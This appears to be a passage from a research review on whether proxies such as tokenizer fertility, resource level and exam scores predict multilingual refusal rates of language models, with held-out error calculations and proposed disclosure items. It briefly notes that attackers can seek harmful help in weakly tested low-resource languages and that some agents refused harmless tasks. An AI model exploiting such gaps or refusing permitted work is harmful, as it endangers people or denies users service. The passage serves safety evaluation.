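When both models trained on the same number of tokens, the one with the repaired tokenizer did 4.43% better. Training the model with the faulty tokenizer on as much text as the other closed about 86% of the gap but took 59% more compute. So most of the benefit of lower fertility came from training on more text. The remaining difference could be due to chance, since it is small and each model was trained only once. A safety test should include all three conditions. If the repaired tokenizer improved refusal only with equal tokens, fertility would matter because it limits how much text the model trains on. If it also improved refusal with equal text, the way the tokenizer splits words would matter in itself.

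Shah and colleagues suggest why tokenizer measures might be more informative than the amount of training text. A model may have a weaker grasp of the meaning of heavily split words, so the refusals it learned in safety training don't trigger. Researchers could test this by running the safety training once in English alone and once in all the languages. If the explanation is right, repairing the tokenization should help most after English-only training, when refusal in Hindi depends entirely on what carries over from English.

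A large number of tokens does not seem to cause refusals by itself. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, among requests to rewrite hateful text without the hate, the texts models wrongly refused were about as long in tokens as the rest. But a text can be long without its words being heavily split, so this doesn't rule out an effect of fertility (tokens per word).

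Lower fertility is not certain to help, either. Meister trained a tokenizer on six well-resourced languages instead of 30, which left it with fewer word pieces for other languages. Bits per byte still improved slightly on a test made up mostly of languages the model had never seen.

The test would be affordable for a well-funded university group. Regmi and colleagues' three models took 19.1 hours to train on one Nvidia H100 processor, but at 268 million parameters they are probably too small to follow instructions well. A model the size of those in *TokSuite* would take roughly 500 hours at the same efficiency. The total would be several times that, because each condition needs repeated runs to show how much refusal varies by chance.

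Even a clear effect of fertility on refusal would not make fertility a good predictor. If repairing a tokenizer raised the refusal rate in Hindi by five points, developers would have a reason to repair it. But differences in training text and safety training can make refusal rates differ by 40 points or more between languages, and fertility could predict those gaps badly.

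## Whether predictions hold for languages and models left out

The developer in the Amharic example needs a refusal rate for a language with no safety results. A held-out language test can show how far off such predictions tend to be, but a correlation across tested languages can't show that the prediction for Amharic would be right. Researchers have repeatedly run held-out tests on predictions of accuracy, but hardly ever on predictions of refusal. Several safety studies do report enough figures to calculate how far off some simple predictions would have been.

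### The standard a proxy has to meet

To be worth using, a proxy has to predict left-out languages better than the average refusal rate of the tested ones does. The skill score compares the errors of the two:

skill = 1 − (sum of squared errors using the proxy ÷ sum of squared errors using the average)

A skill score uses the same scale as R², so 0 means the line predicts no better than the average, and a negative score means it predicts worse. Researchers often compute R² on the same languages they used to fit the line, but for a skill score they must calculate both the line and the average without the languages being predicted.

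Dahir's pilot compared Llama 3's refusal rate in five languages with his resource index, and it is small enough to show the calculation. The table shows the refusal rate predicted for each language by a straight line fitted to the other four, capped at 100%.

| Left-out language | Measured refusal | Average of the other four | Predicted from the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 60% | 100% |
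| French | 100% | 60% | 97% |
| Arabic | 93% | 62% | 50% |
| Swahili | 47% | 73% | 49% |
| Somali | 0% | 85% | 47% |

The squared errors total about 4,100 with the index and 12,100 with the average, so the skill is 0.66. A line fitted to all five languages has an R² of 0.77. The index passes the test, but its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 29 points. It predicts about 50% for each of Arabic, Swahili and Somali, although their measured rates run from 93% down to 0%. The skill score is also very uncertain because it is based on only five languages.

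### Resource level in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues grouped their 23 languages by resource level but did not use the groups to predict refusal. The refusal rates they report for three models are enough to test such predictions. For each left-out language, the prediction is the model's average refusal rate in the other languages at the same resource level. It must be more accurate than the model's average across all 22 other languages.

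| Model | Typical error, plain average | Typical error, same resource level | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.7 points | 9.1 points | 0.87 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0 points | 6.1 points | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2 points | 12.0 points | 0.76 |

Resource level easily passes this test, and a developer can look it up without measuring anything. Fertility or translation ability would therefore be worth measuring only if it predicted safety better than the average for languages at the same resource level, not just the average across all languages.

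Most of this predictive skill comes from separating the six low-resource languages from the other 17. Within the low-resource group, refusal rates still range from 4.4% in Amharic to 43.5% in Yoruba for Qwen, from 54.9% in Burmese to 86.2% in Swahili for Gemma, and from 9.8% in Amharic to 44.8% in Khmer for Llama. The typical prediction error in these languages is 11 to 16 points, compared with two or three points in high-resource languages for Qwen and Gemma. Llama's error in high-resource languages is about 11 points, mainly because it refused only 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese but at least 80.6% in the other nine.

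The method can be unreliable for a single language, as it is for Amharic. A developer who had tested Qwen in the other five low-resource languages would have predicted a refusal rate of 34% in Amharic, but the measured rate was 4.4%. For Llama, the prediction would have been 37%, and the measured rate was 9.8%. For Gemma, the prediction would have been off by only three points. Amharic accounts for nearly half of Qwen's total squared error over the 23 languages.

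A finer measure of the language alone, such as its exact share of Common Crawl, could not fix this for all three models, because their refusal rates rank the six languages differently. Swahili has the highest refusal rate for Gemma and the second lowest for Qwen. Yoruba has the highest for Qwen and the second lowest for the other two models, though Qwen also refused many harmless requests in Yoruba. Over the six languages, the rank correlation is −0.43 between Qwen and Gemma, 0.09 between Gemma and Llama, and 0.37 between Qwen and Llama. Six languages are too few to distinguish these values reliably, but the results show no sign of a common order that a single number per language could capture.

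Leaving out one language at a time also makes the task easier than the developer's, because five other low-resource languages stay in the data. Suppose the developer had tested only the 17 high- and medium-resource languages and used the medium-resource average as the nearest available guide:

| Model | Prediction for low-resource languages | Measured average | Typical error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
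| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.4% | 28.8% | 47 points | 0.22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.5% | 70.3% | 24 points | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.8% | 32.5% | 39 points | 0.30 |

The skill is still above zero because using the average of all 17 tested languages as the prediction gives an even larger error. A proxy can therefore pass the test and still be wrong by 40 points, so a study should report the proxy's typical error alongside its skill.

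### Single replies in a left-out language

Zhang and colleagues ran the only published test of safety predictions for languages left out of the fit. They refitted their item response equation without one language's results, then predicted which replies in that language were safe. In a separate test, they left out a whole model family, such as Grok. The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance.

| Information used | One language left out | One model family left out |
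|---|---|---|
| Average safety rate of the language | 0.500 | 0.541 |
| Average safety rate of the model | 0.701 | 0.500 |
| Average safety rate of the model in that language | 0.500 | 0.541 |
| Average safety rate of the prompt in that language | 0.500 | 0.863 |
| The equation without τ | 0.875 | 0.807 |
| The full equation | 0.875 | 0.834 |

With a language left out, the equation scored 0.875 on average and between 0.765 and 0.910 in individual languages. The three methods that use the language's own rates fell to exactly 0.500. The equation's lead over them is less impressive than it looks, because that score was unavoidable. Without results in Swahili, for example, they have no Swahili rate to use and must give every Swahili reply the same score.

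The equation did better because it still included information about the models and the prompts. With no Swahili results, the data can't determine how hard the language is (γ), how each model does in it (δ) or how hard each prompt becomes in it (τ). That leaves essentially α × (θ − β), where θ is how safe the model is in general, β is how difficult the prompt is and α is how sharply the prompt separates models. This would explain why τ made no difference here, although it raised the AUC by about 0.05 when Zhang and colleagues hid random results.

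A developer wants to know the overall refusal rate in Swahili, but AUC depends only on the order of the scores and doesn't measure how well the equation predicts that rate. Suppose half the prompts are easy to handle safely and half are hard, and the equation predicts safe replies to 98% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. Here are two invented languages in which to test it:

| | Safe on easy prompts | Safe on hard prompts | Safe overall | AUC |
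|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 98% | 80% | 89% | |
| Language A, measured | 98% | 80% | 89% | 0.73 |
| Language B, measured | 70% | 20% | 45% | 0.75 |

The predicted overall rate is exactly right in language A and 44 points too high in language B, but the AUC is slightly higher in B. A predictor with an AUC of 0.875 can therefore predict the overall rate well or very badly.

Even as a test of single replies, the comparison omits an obvious baseline, the prompt's average safety rate in the other languages. Prompts mattered more than models when Zhang and colleagues hid random results, so that average alone might come close to 0.875.

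Zhang and colleagues have published their data, so they or others could check the overall rates. For each model and left-out language, they would average the predicted probabilities and compare the result with the measured rate, then compute the skill over all ten languages. They could then predict γ for the left-out language from its resource level or from fertility and see whether the skill improves. The published test uses no such proxy.

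When Zhang and colleagues left out a model family, a simple lookup scored 0.863 and the equation scored 0.834. For each prompt in each language, the lookup uses the share of safe replies from the other four families. Zhang and colleagues explain that the equation lacks the results needed to place the new family on its safety scale. But the lookup can't estimate the family's overall safety either. Over the ten languages, the worst Grok configuration gave unsafe answers to 28.1% of prompts, while no configuration from another family exceeded 11.8%. A lookup built from the other families would have underestimated that Grok configuration's unsafe rate by at least 16 percentage points, even if it ranked the prompts well.

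### Predicting a new model

A developer may also have refusal rates for several older models and want to predict the rate for a new one. The three models that Aziz and colleagues tested refused an average of 28.8% (Qwen), 32.5% (Llama) and 70.3% (Gemma) of harmful requests in low-resource languages. Using the average of two models to predict the third gives an error of about 23 percentage points for Qwen, 17 for Llama and 40 for Gemma. The prompts, languages and grader were the same for all three, so the errors come from differences between the models.

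A proxy that describes the model might reduce these errors, but three models are too few to find one. For example, a line through Qwen and Llama that predicts low-resource refusal from high-resource refusal gives 13% for Gemma, which is even worse than the average of the two. Using their English refusal rates instead gives 39%, which is somewhat better. A line fits any two points exactly, so a small change in the proxy can change the prediction a lot.

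These rates can also show whether a developer learns more about a language from the same model's results in similar languages or from other models' results in that language. The table compares typical errors across the six low-resource languages.

| Model predicted | From its own refusal rates in the other five languages | From the other two models' rates in the same language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.6 points | 26.5 points |
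| Gemma 2 9B | 11.3 points | 42.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.3 points | 20.4 points |

The model's own results were the better predictor in all three cases. This fits the view that safety training determines much of the result. It also suggests that a developer short of money should test its own model in a few low-resource languages before relying on another model's Amharic score. However, three models of similar size are weak evidence for a general rule.

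Neuwinger and colleagues tested eight open models, enough to check how well English results, which most developers already have, predict safety in other languages. They gave each model two sets of harmful prompts, in English and in translation, and recorded the share of prompts that got unsafe help. The correlation between the English rate and the average rate in translation is 0.34 on prompts from HarmBench, a public safety test, and 0.59 on prompts from WildGuardMix, another public collection.

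Both correlations are positive, but the English rate fails the left-out test on both sets. Fitting a line to seven models and predicting the eighth gives a skill of −0.27 on HarmBench and −0.53 on WildGuardMix, so guessing the average of the other seven models would have been more accurate. On HarmBench, the largest error is for Olmo. No English attack on it succeeded, so the line predicts a rate of 1.5% in translation, but the measured rate was 13.7%. On WildGuardMix, Llama has the highest English rate, at 6.7%, so the line predicts 21.5% in translation, but the measured rate was 5.6%. Llama alone accounts for two-thirds of the squared error on that set, so the exact score isn't very informative, but a developer can't know in advance whether its own model will be an exception.

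### The published evidence

No published study appears to have predicted refusal or harmful compliance in left-out languages from fertility, perplexity, translation ability or general benchmark scores. Dahir's index comes closest, but he did not leave any languages out. Neuwinger and colleagues report results for held-out languages, but they held these out of a model's safety training, not out of the data used to fit a predictor.

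The table lists the main studies that relate easy-to-obtain measures to safety, followed by some that relate such measures to other outcomes. "Calculated" marks results that the researchers did not report but that follow from their published rates.

| Study | Proxy | Outcome | Languages and models | Fitted or left out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahir's pilot | Index that includes fertility | Refusal | 5 languages, 1 model | Fitted; languages left out (calculated) | Rank correlation 0.97; skill 0.66 |
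| Dahir's Somali test | Fertility | Refusal | 1 language, 4 models | Fitted | Rank correlation −0.2 |
| Aziz and colleagues | Resource level | Refusal | 23 languages, 3 models | Languages left out (calculated) | Skill 0.74 to 0.87 |
| Ivanova | Separation of activations | Refusal | 5 languages, 1 model | Fitted | Lower separation, fewer refusals, with one exception |
| Choi and colleagues | Exam score | Successful attacks | 10 languages, 10 models | Fitted | Correlation −0.47, or −0.03 without model and language averages |
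| Zhang and colleagues | Safety of the same models and prompts in other languages | Safety of single replies | 10 languages, 61 configurations | Languages left out | AUC 0.875 |
| Neuwinger and colleagues | English attack success | Attack success in translation | Up to 60 languages, 8 models | Models left out (calculated) | Skill −0.27 and −0.53 |
| *IndicSafe* | Script coverage of two tokenizers | Safe replies and refusals | 12 languages, 10 models | Neither | No unknown tokens in any language |
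| Shah and colleagues | Resource tier, then also family and script | Agreement with the user | 38 languages, 6 models | Fitted | R² 0.324 to 0.716, then 0.610 to 0.905 |
| *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* | Fertility and Common Crawl share | Length and direction of the assistant axis | 30 languages, 1 model | Fitted | Share significant for both, fertility for direction only |
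| Davey and colleagues | Translation ability, fertility, resource level | Repetitive answers | 13 languages, 23 models | Fitted | Only translation ability significant in the main version |
| Meister | Fertility | Bits per byte | 215 languages, 29 tokenizers | Fitted | Correlation 0.22 on trained languages, −0.57 on all |

In their present form, some of the fitted results cannot be used to make predictions for every left-out language. If Shah and colleagues left out Khmer, their fuller regression could not make a prediction for it, because no other language in the data uses its script. The same is true of 12 other languages. The regression could not make a prediction for Amharic either, because none of the 38 languages uses the Ethiopic script.

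The table has no row for perplexity because its relation to safety is untested, though it can be very closely related to ability. *Massively Multilingual Joint Segmentation and Glossing* (2026) describes a model that glosses sentences by labeling each meaningful part of a word, which helps linguists document little-studied languages. The model's perplexity in each language accounted for 95.1% of the variance in its error rate (r² = 0.951). The paper suggests that software could use perplexity to decide when the glosses are good enough to show.

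The perplexity in the glossing result came from a model trained to write glosses, on data for the same task, so low perplexity and few glossing errors measure nearly the same thing. A developer would measure perplexity on ordinary Amharic text and use it to predict whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is much less closely related to that perplexity. The glossing result is also a fitted relation, so even for ability it doesn't show how large the prediction errors would be in a new language.

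The missing test of fertility would take little work. The refusal rates from Aziz and colleagues are public, and the tokenizers of all three models are free to download. Because the prompts are translations of one another, a researcher could divide the number of tokens in each language by the number in English instead of counting words. Fertility would add something useful only if it brought the typical error in low-resource languages below the 11 to 16 points that resource level already achieves. With only six such languages, the test could detect a large improvement but probably not a small one.

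## What a proxy can do in a safety argument

A proxy that is typically off by 11 to 16 points, as resource level is in low-resource languages, can't show that a model is safe in Amharic, but it may be good enough to tell a developer to test Amharic before Hindi. How accurate a proxy must be depends on its job in the safety argument, meaning the evidence a developer offers that a model is safe enough to release. A developer could use a proxy:

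- to choose which languages to test next
- to warn that an existing safety claim may not extend to some language
- to stand in for a test that nobody has run

A proxy needs the least evidence when it is used to choose which language to test next. It only has to identify problem languages more often than the developer's current method does, and when it is wrong, the developer runs one test that finds no problem.

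A proxy can support a warning without predicting a refusal rate. Suppose a developer reports 95% refusal in ten languages, with fertility between 1.2 and 2.5 tokens per word. If Amharic has a fertility of 4.0, the developer can warn that it is well outside the tested range. The developer needs some evidence that fertility and refusal are related, but not a fitted line that holds at 4.0. If Amharic had a fertility of 2.0, the lack of a warning would not show that the model is safe in Amharic.

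Standing in for a test takes the most evidence, because no test follows to correct a wrong prediction.

### One proxy, three results

In a hypothetical example, a model falls below a developer's minimum refusal rate in 30 of 100 untested languages, but the developer doesn't know which 30. A proxy flags 40 of the languages as likely problems and clears the other 60.

| | Below the minimum | Meets the minimum | Total |
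|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Cleared | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| All | 30 | 70 | 100 |

If the developer can afford 40 tests, testing the 40 languages the proxy flags finds 24 problem languages, while testing 40 at random would find 12 on average. The proxy doubles the number of problem languages found for the same money, even though 16 of its flags are wrong.

The 16 flagged languages that meet the safety standard matter more when the proxy serves as a warning. A flagged language has a 60% chance of failing the standard, compared with 30% for any language on the whole list. That justifies telling customers that the safety results may not apply to flagged languages. It is a weaker reason to withdraw the model from all 40 of them, since speakers of 16 would lose a service that met the standard.

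Used in place of testing, the proxy supports the claim that the model meets the minimum in the 60 cleared languages. The claim is false for six of them. A company that launched in ten of the cleared languages, picked at random, would have about a 68% chance of including at least one of the six. A developer might accept this risk for a model that can do little harm, but it seems hard to justify for one that could help with a serious cyberattack.

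People looking for harmful help also don't pick languages at random, and they need only one that works. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises broader language coverage for tests of deliberate attacks, because attackers can exploit a language with few ordinary users (*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, 2026).

The 10% also depends on how many of the untested languages are unsafe. Suppose the model fell below the minimum in 60 of the 100, and the proxy still flagged 80% of the unsafe languages and 23% of the safe ones. It would then clear about 43 languages, and 12 of those, or 28%, would be unsafe. Developers tend to test the best-served languages first, so a larger share of the untested ones is probably unsafe. An error rate measured on tested languages is therefore likely to be too low.

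The same difficulty arises when a proxy predicts a rate instead of flagging languages. Suppose the minimum rate is 90% and the proxy's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a typical size of 12 points. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 90%, the developer would need a prediction about 1.64 × 12, or 20, points higher. That is 110%, which is impossible. The typical error would have to be below about six points for any prediction to support the claim. This calculation is rough, because errors near 100% don't follow a bell curve, but it shows that a proxy that ranks languages well can still be too imprecise to establish that a particular language meets the minimum.

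### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports ability tests in many more languages than safety tests. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests covering 16 policy areas, in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation), 96.34% of replies did not facilitate the harm. In the same seven languages, the model refused 0.09% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

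Of the general exams in the same card, one covers 42 languages, another covers 44, and a third covers ten Indian languages plus English. Together the exams include Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, which the harmful-request test does not cover. Neither section uses the exam scores to estimate how the model handles harmful requests in languages outside that test. Omitting such an estimate seems right, given how poorly exam scores like these have predicted safety elsewhere.

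Outsiders couldn't make the estimate from the card either. Anthropic pools the safety results across the seven languages and gives the exam results as averages, so the card doesn't give both a safety figure and an exam figure for any single language. Pooling can also hide a weak language. If each language had the same number of prompts and the model gave no harmful replies in six of them, a pooled rate of 96.34% would mean a rate of about 74% in the seventh. This is an extreme case, but the pooled figure doesn't rule it out.

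The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on a single aggregate score. It recommends reporting results by language, by dialect or script where relevant, by type of harm and by the method used to elicit the answer, along with how often raters disagreed. It also proposes tiers of languages, with full testing for some, basic testing for others and a minimum safety floor for low-resource languages. Developers would choose which languages to test using criteria that include number of speakers, language family, script, regional threats and low-resource status, which is itself a proxy.

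The brief also points out that when safety drops outside English, the fault may lie in the model, in the separate classifiers that screen requests and replies in the finished product, or in both. Fertility and exam scores describe only the model, so neither they nor better proxies of the same kind can show whether a classifier works in Amharic.

### What the public institutes measured

Several governments have AI safety institutes or similar offices, which test models together through an international network. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) count three published joint exercises. In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B in late 2024, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The multilingual part was an exam in 14 languages, so it measured ability rather than safety.

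The network turned to safety in 2025 with *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institutes newly translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models in ten languages. They chose a mix of higher- and lower-resourced languages in which they had fluent staff. Human annotators judged whether each reply was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant. The average acceptability rate was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, and every language was within about 10 to 15% of English.

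In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points, depending on the type of harm. No proxy that describes only the language could have predicted both models' results.

The Cantonese results are another reason not to infer safety from ability. The Canadian institute cites earlier work that found a performance gap of around 20% between Cantonese and English, but the two tested models gave unacceptable replies about equally often in both languages. The comparison is loose because the 20% comes from different research and the Cantonese prompts covered only privacy, sensitive information and intellectual property. Safeguards on intellectual property were the strongest of any category in most languages, which left little room for a gap to appear.

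*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the follow-up, which tested models as agents that use tools. The part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information covered English and eight other languages. A larger closed model passed about 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and a smaller open one passed about 14% to 35%. Overall, the larger model did better in English than in the other languages, but the smaller one did not. The languages did not rank consistently across types of risk.

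Part of that disorder may be noise. Each model ran 156 tasks once in each language, so a pass rate of 40% has a sampling error of about eight points either way. The pass rate also mixes safety with ability. An agent failed a harmless task if it refused to do it, and failed some underspecified tasks if it couldn't use the tools. An ability measure might predict the pass rate fairly well just because ability is part of the score.

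The two safety exercises provide measured results for checking a proxy, but with only ten languages and two anonymous models, the check is limited. Neither exercise aimed to predict safety in languages outside the list.

### What a proxy-based claim should disclose

A developer who does rest a claim on a proxy should publish enough for readers to judge which use the proxy can support. Here is the minimum, with invented entries for a claim based on fertility:

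| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Share of 500 harmful requests that the model refused, with incomprehension responses listed separately |
| Model version | Version 2.1, after its final safety training |
| Languages fitted | 20 named languages, five of them low-resource |
| Held-out error | Typically 8 points, but 14 points in the five low-resource languages |
| Range of proxy values checked | Fertility from 1.2 to 3.1 tokens per word |

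A reader could see from this table that a prediction for Amharic, at a fertility of 4.0, lies outside anything the developer checked, and that the 14-point error matters more for Amharic than the 8-point error.

The developer should define the outcome exactly because similar-sounding rates can measure different things. Anthropic counts a reply as harmless if it doesn't facilitate the harm. An off-topic reply could therefore count as harmless but not as acceptable under the institutes' measure, which also requires relevance. A line fitted to one of these rates would mispredict the other in languages the model understands poorly. The developer should also state who graded the replies. In the institutes' exercise, the automated judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of replies in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, so grading can go wrong even in a language with plenty of text online.

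The model version matters because safety can change while the tokenizer stays fixed. Even small updates change the measured rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower rate of harmless replies to single requests than the card for Opus 5, published two months earlier, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

Naming the languages lets readers look for gaps they couldn't see from a count. A set of 20 languages offers little evidence about Amharic if 18 of them are European. The held-out error should come with the error of a plain average for comparison.

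No common format for such disclosures exists yet. The Frontier Model Forum lists standard disclosure norms as future work and suggests datasheets that cover the threat model, the baseline, language-specific context, cultural assumptions and handling constraints. Those items suit completed tests, so a datasheet for a predicted rate would also need the five items above.

### Optimising the proxy

Publishing a proxy gives developers a reason to improve the proxy instead of the model's safety. On the invented line from earlier, predicted refusal is 100 minus ten times fertility. If a developer adds many Amharic words to the next model's tokenizer and fertility falls from 4.0 to 2.0, predicted refusal rises from 60% to 80% without any change to the safety training. Other proxies have the same weakness. A developer can raise exam scores by training on similar questions, or lower perplexity by training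 on text like the sample used to measure it.

Developers have good reason to lower fertility even if they don't intend to inflate predicted refusal, because lower fertility makes a model cheaper to run. The one-line repair to the Nepali tokenizer would add 32 points to predicted refusal on the fitted line, regardless of how it affected actual refusal.

The reply to this objection is that spot checks would expose the problem. If the line predicts 80% in Amharic and a test of 100 harmful requests finds 58%, sampling error of about ten points can't explain the gap. The developer would then have to refit the line or drop the claim.

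How well this works depends on the number of languages checked. In the screening example, suppose a new tokenizer lowers fertility everywhere, and the proxy clears all 100 languages, including the 30 unsafe ones. Ten random spot checks would find three or more unsafe languages about 63% of the time. Under the original proxy, with six unsafe languages among 60 cleared, that would happen only about 5% of the time. Three failures in ten would be good evidence that the proxy had stopped working, but ten checks would miss the change more than a third of the time.

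The choice of languages to check also has to be unpredictable. A developer who knew that Amharic and Khmer were on the list could add safety training in only those two. Someone other than the developer should draw the languages at random, after the developer has published the predictions.

A surprise check requires native speakers to review prompts and grade replies, and access to the model and the means to run it. The speakers and the model access are often in different organizations. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each joint exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute translated and annotated Kiswahili material and wrote new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but there is no record of it running a model. A group in that position could tell whether a Kiswahili reply was a refusal, but would need someone else to run a surprise check.
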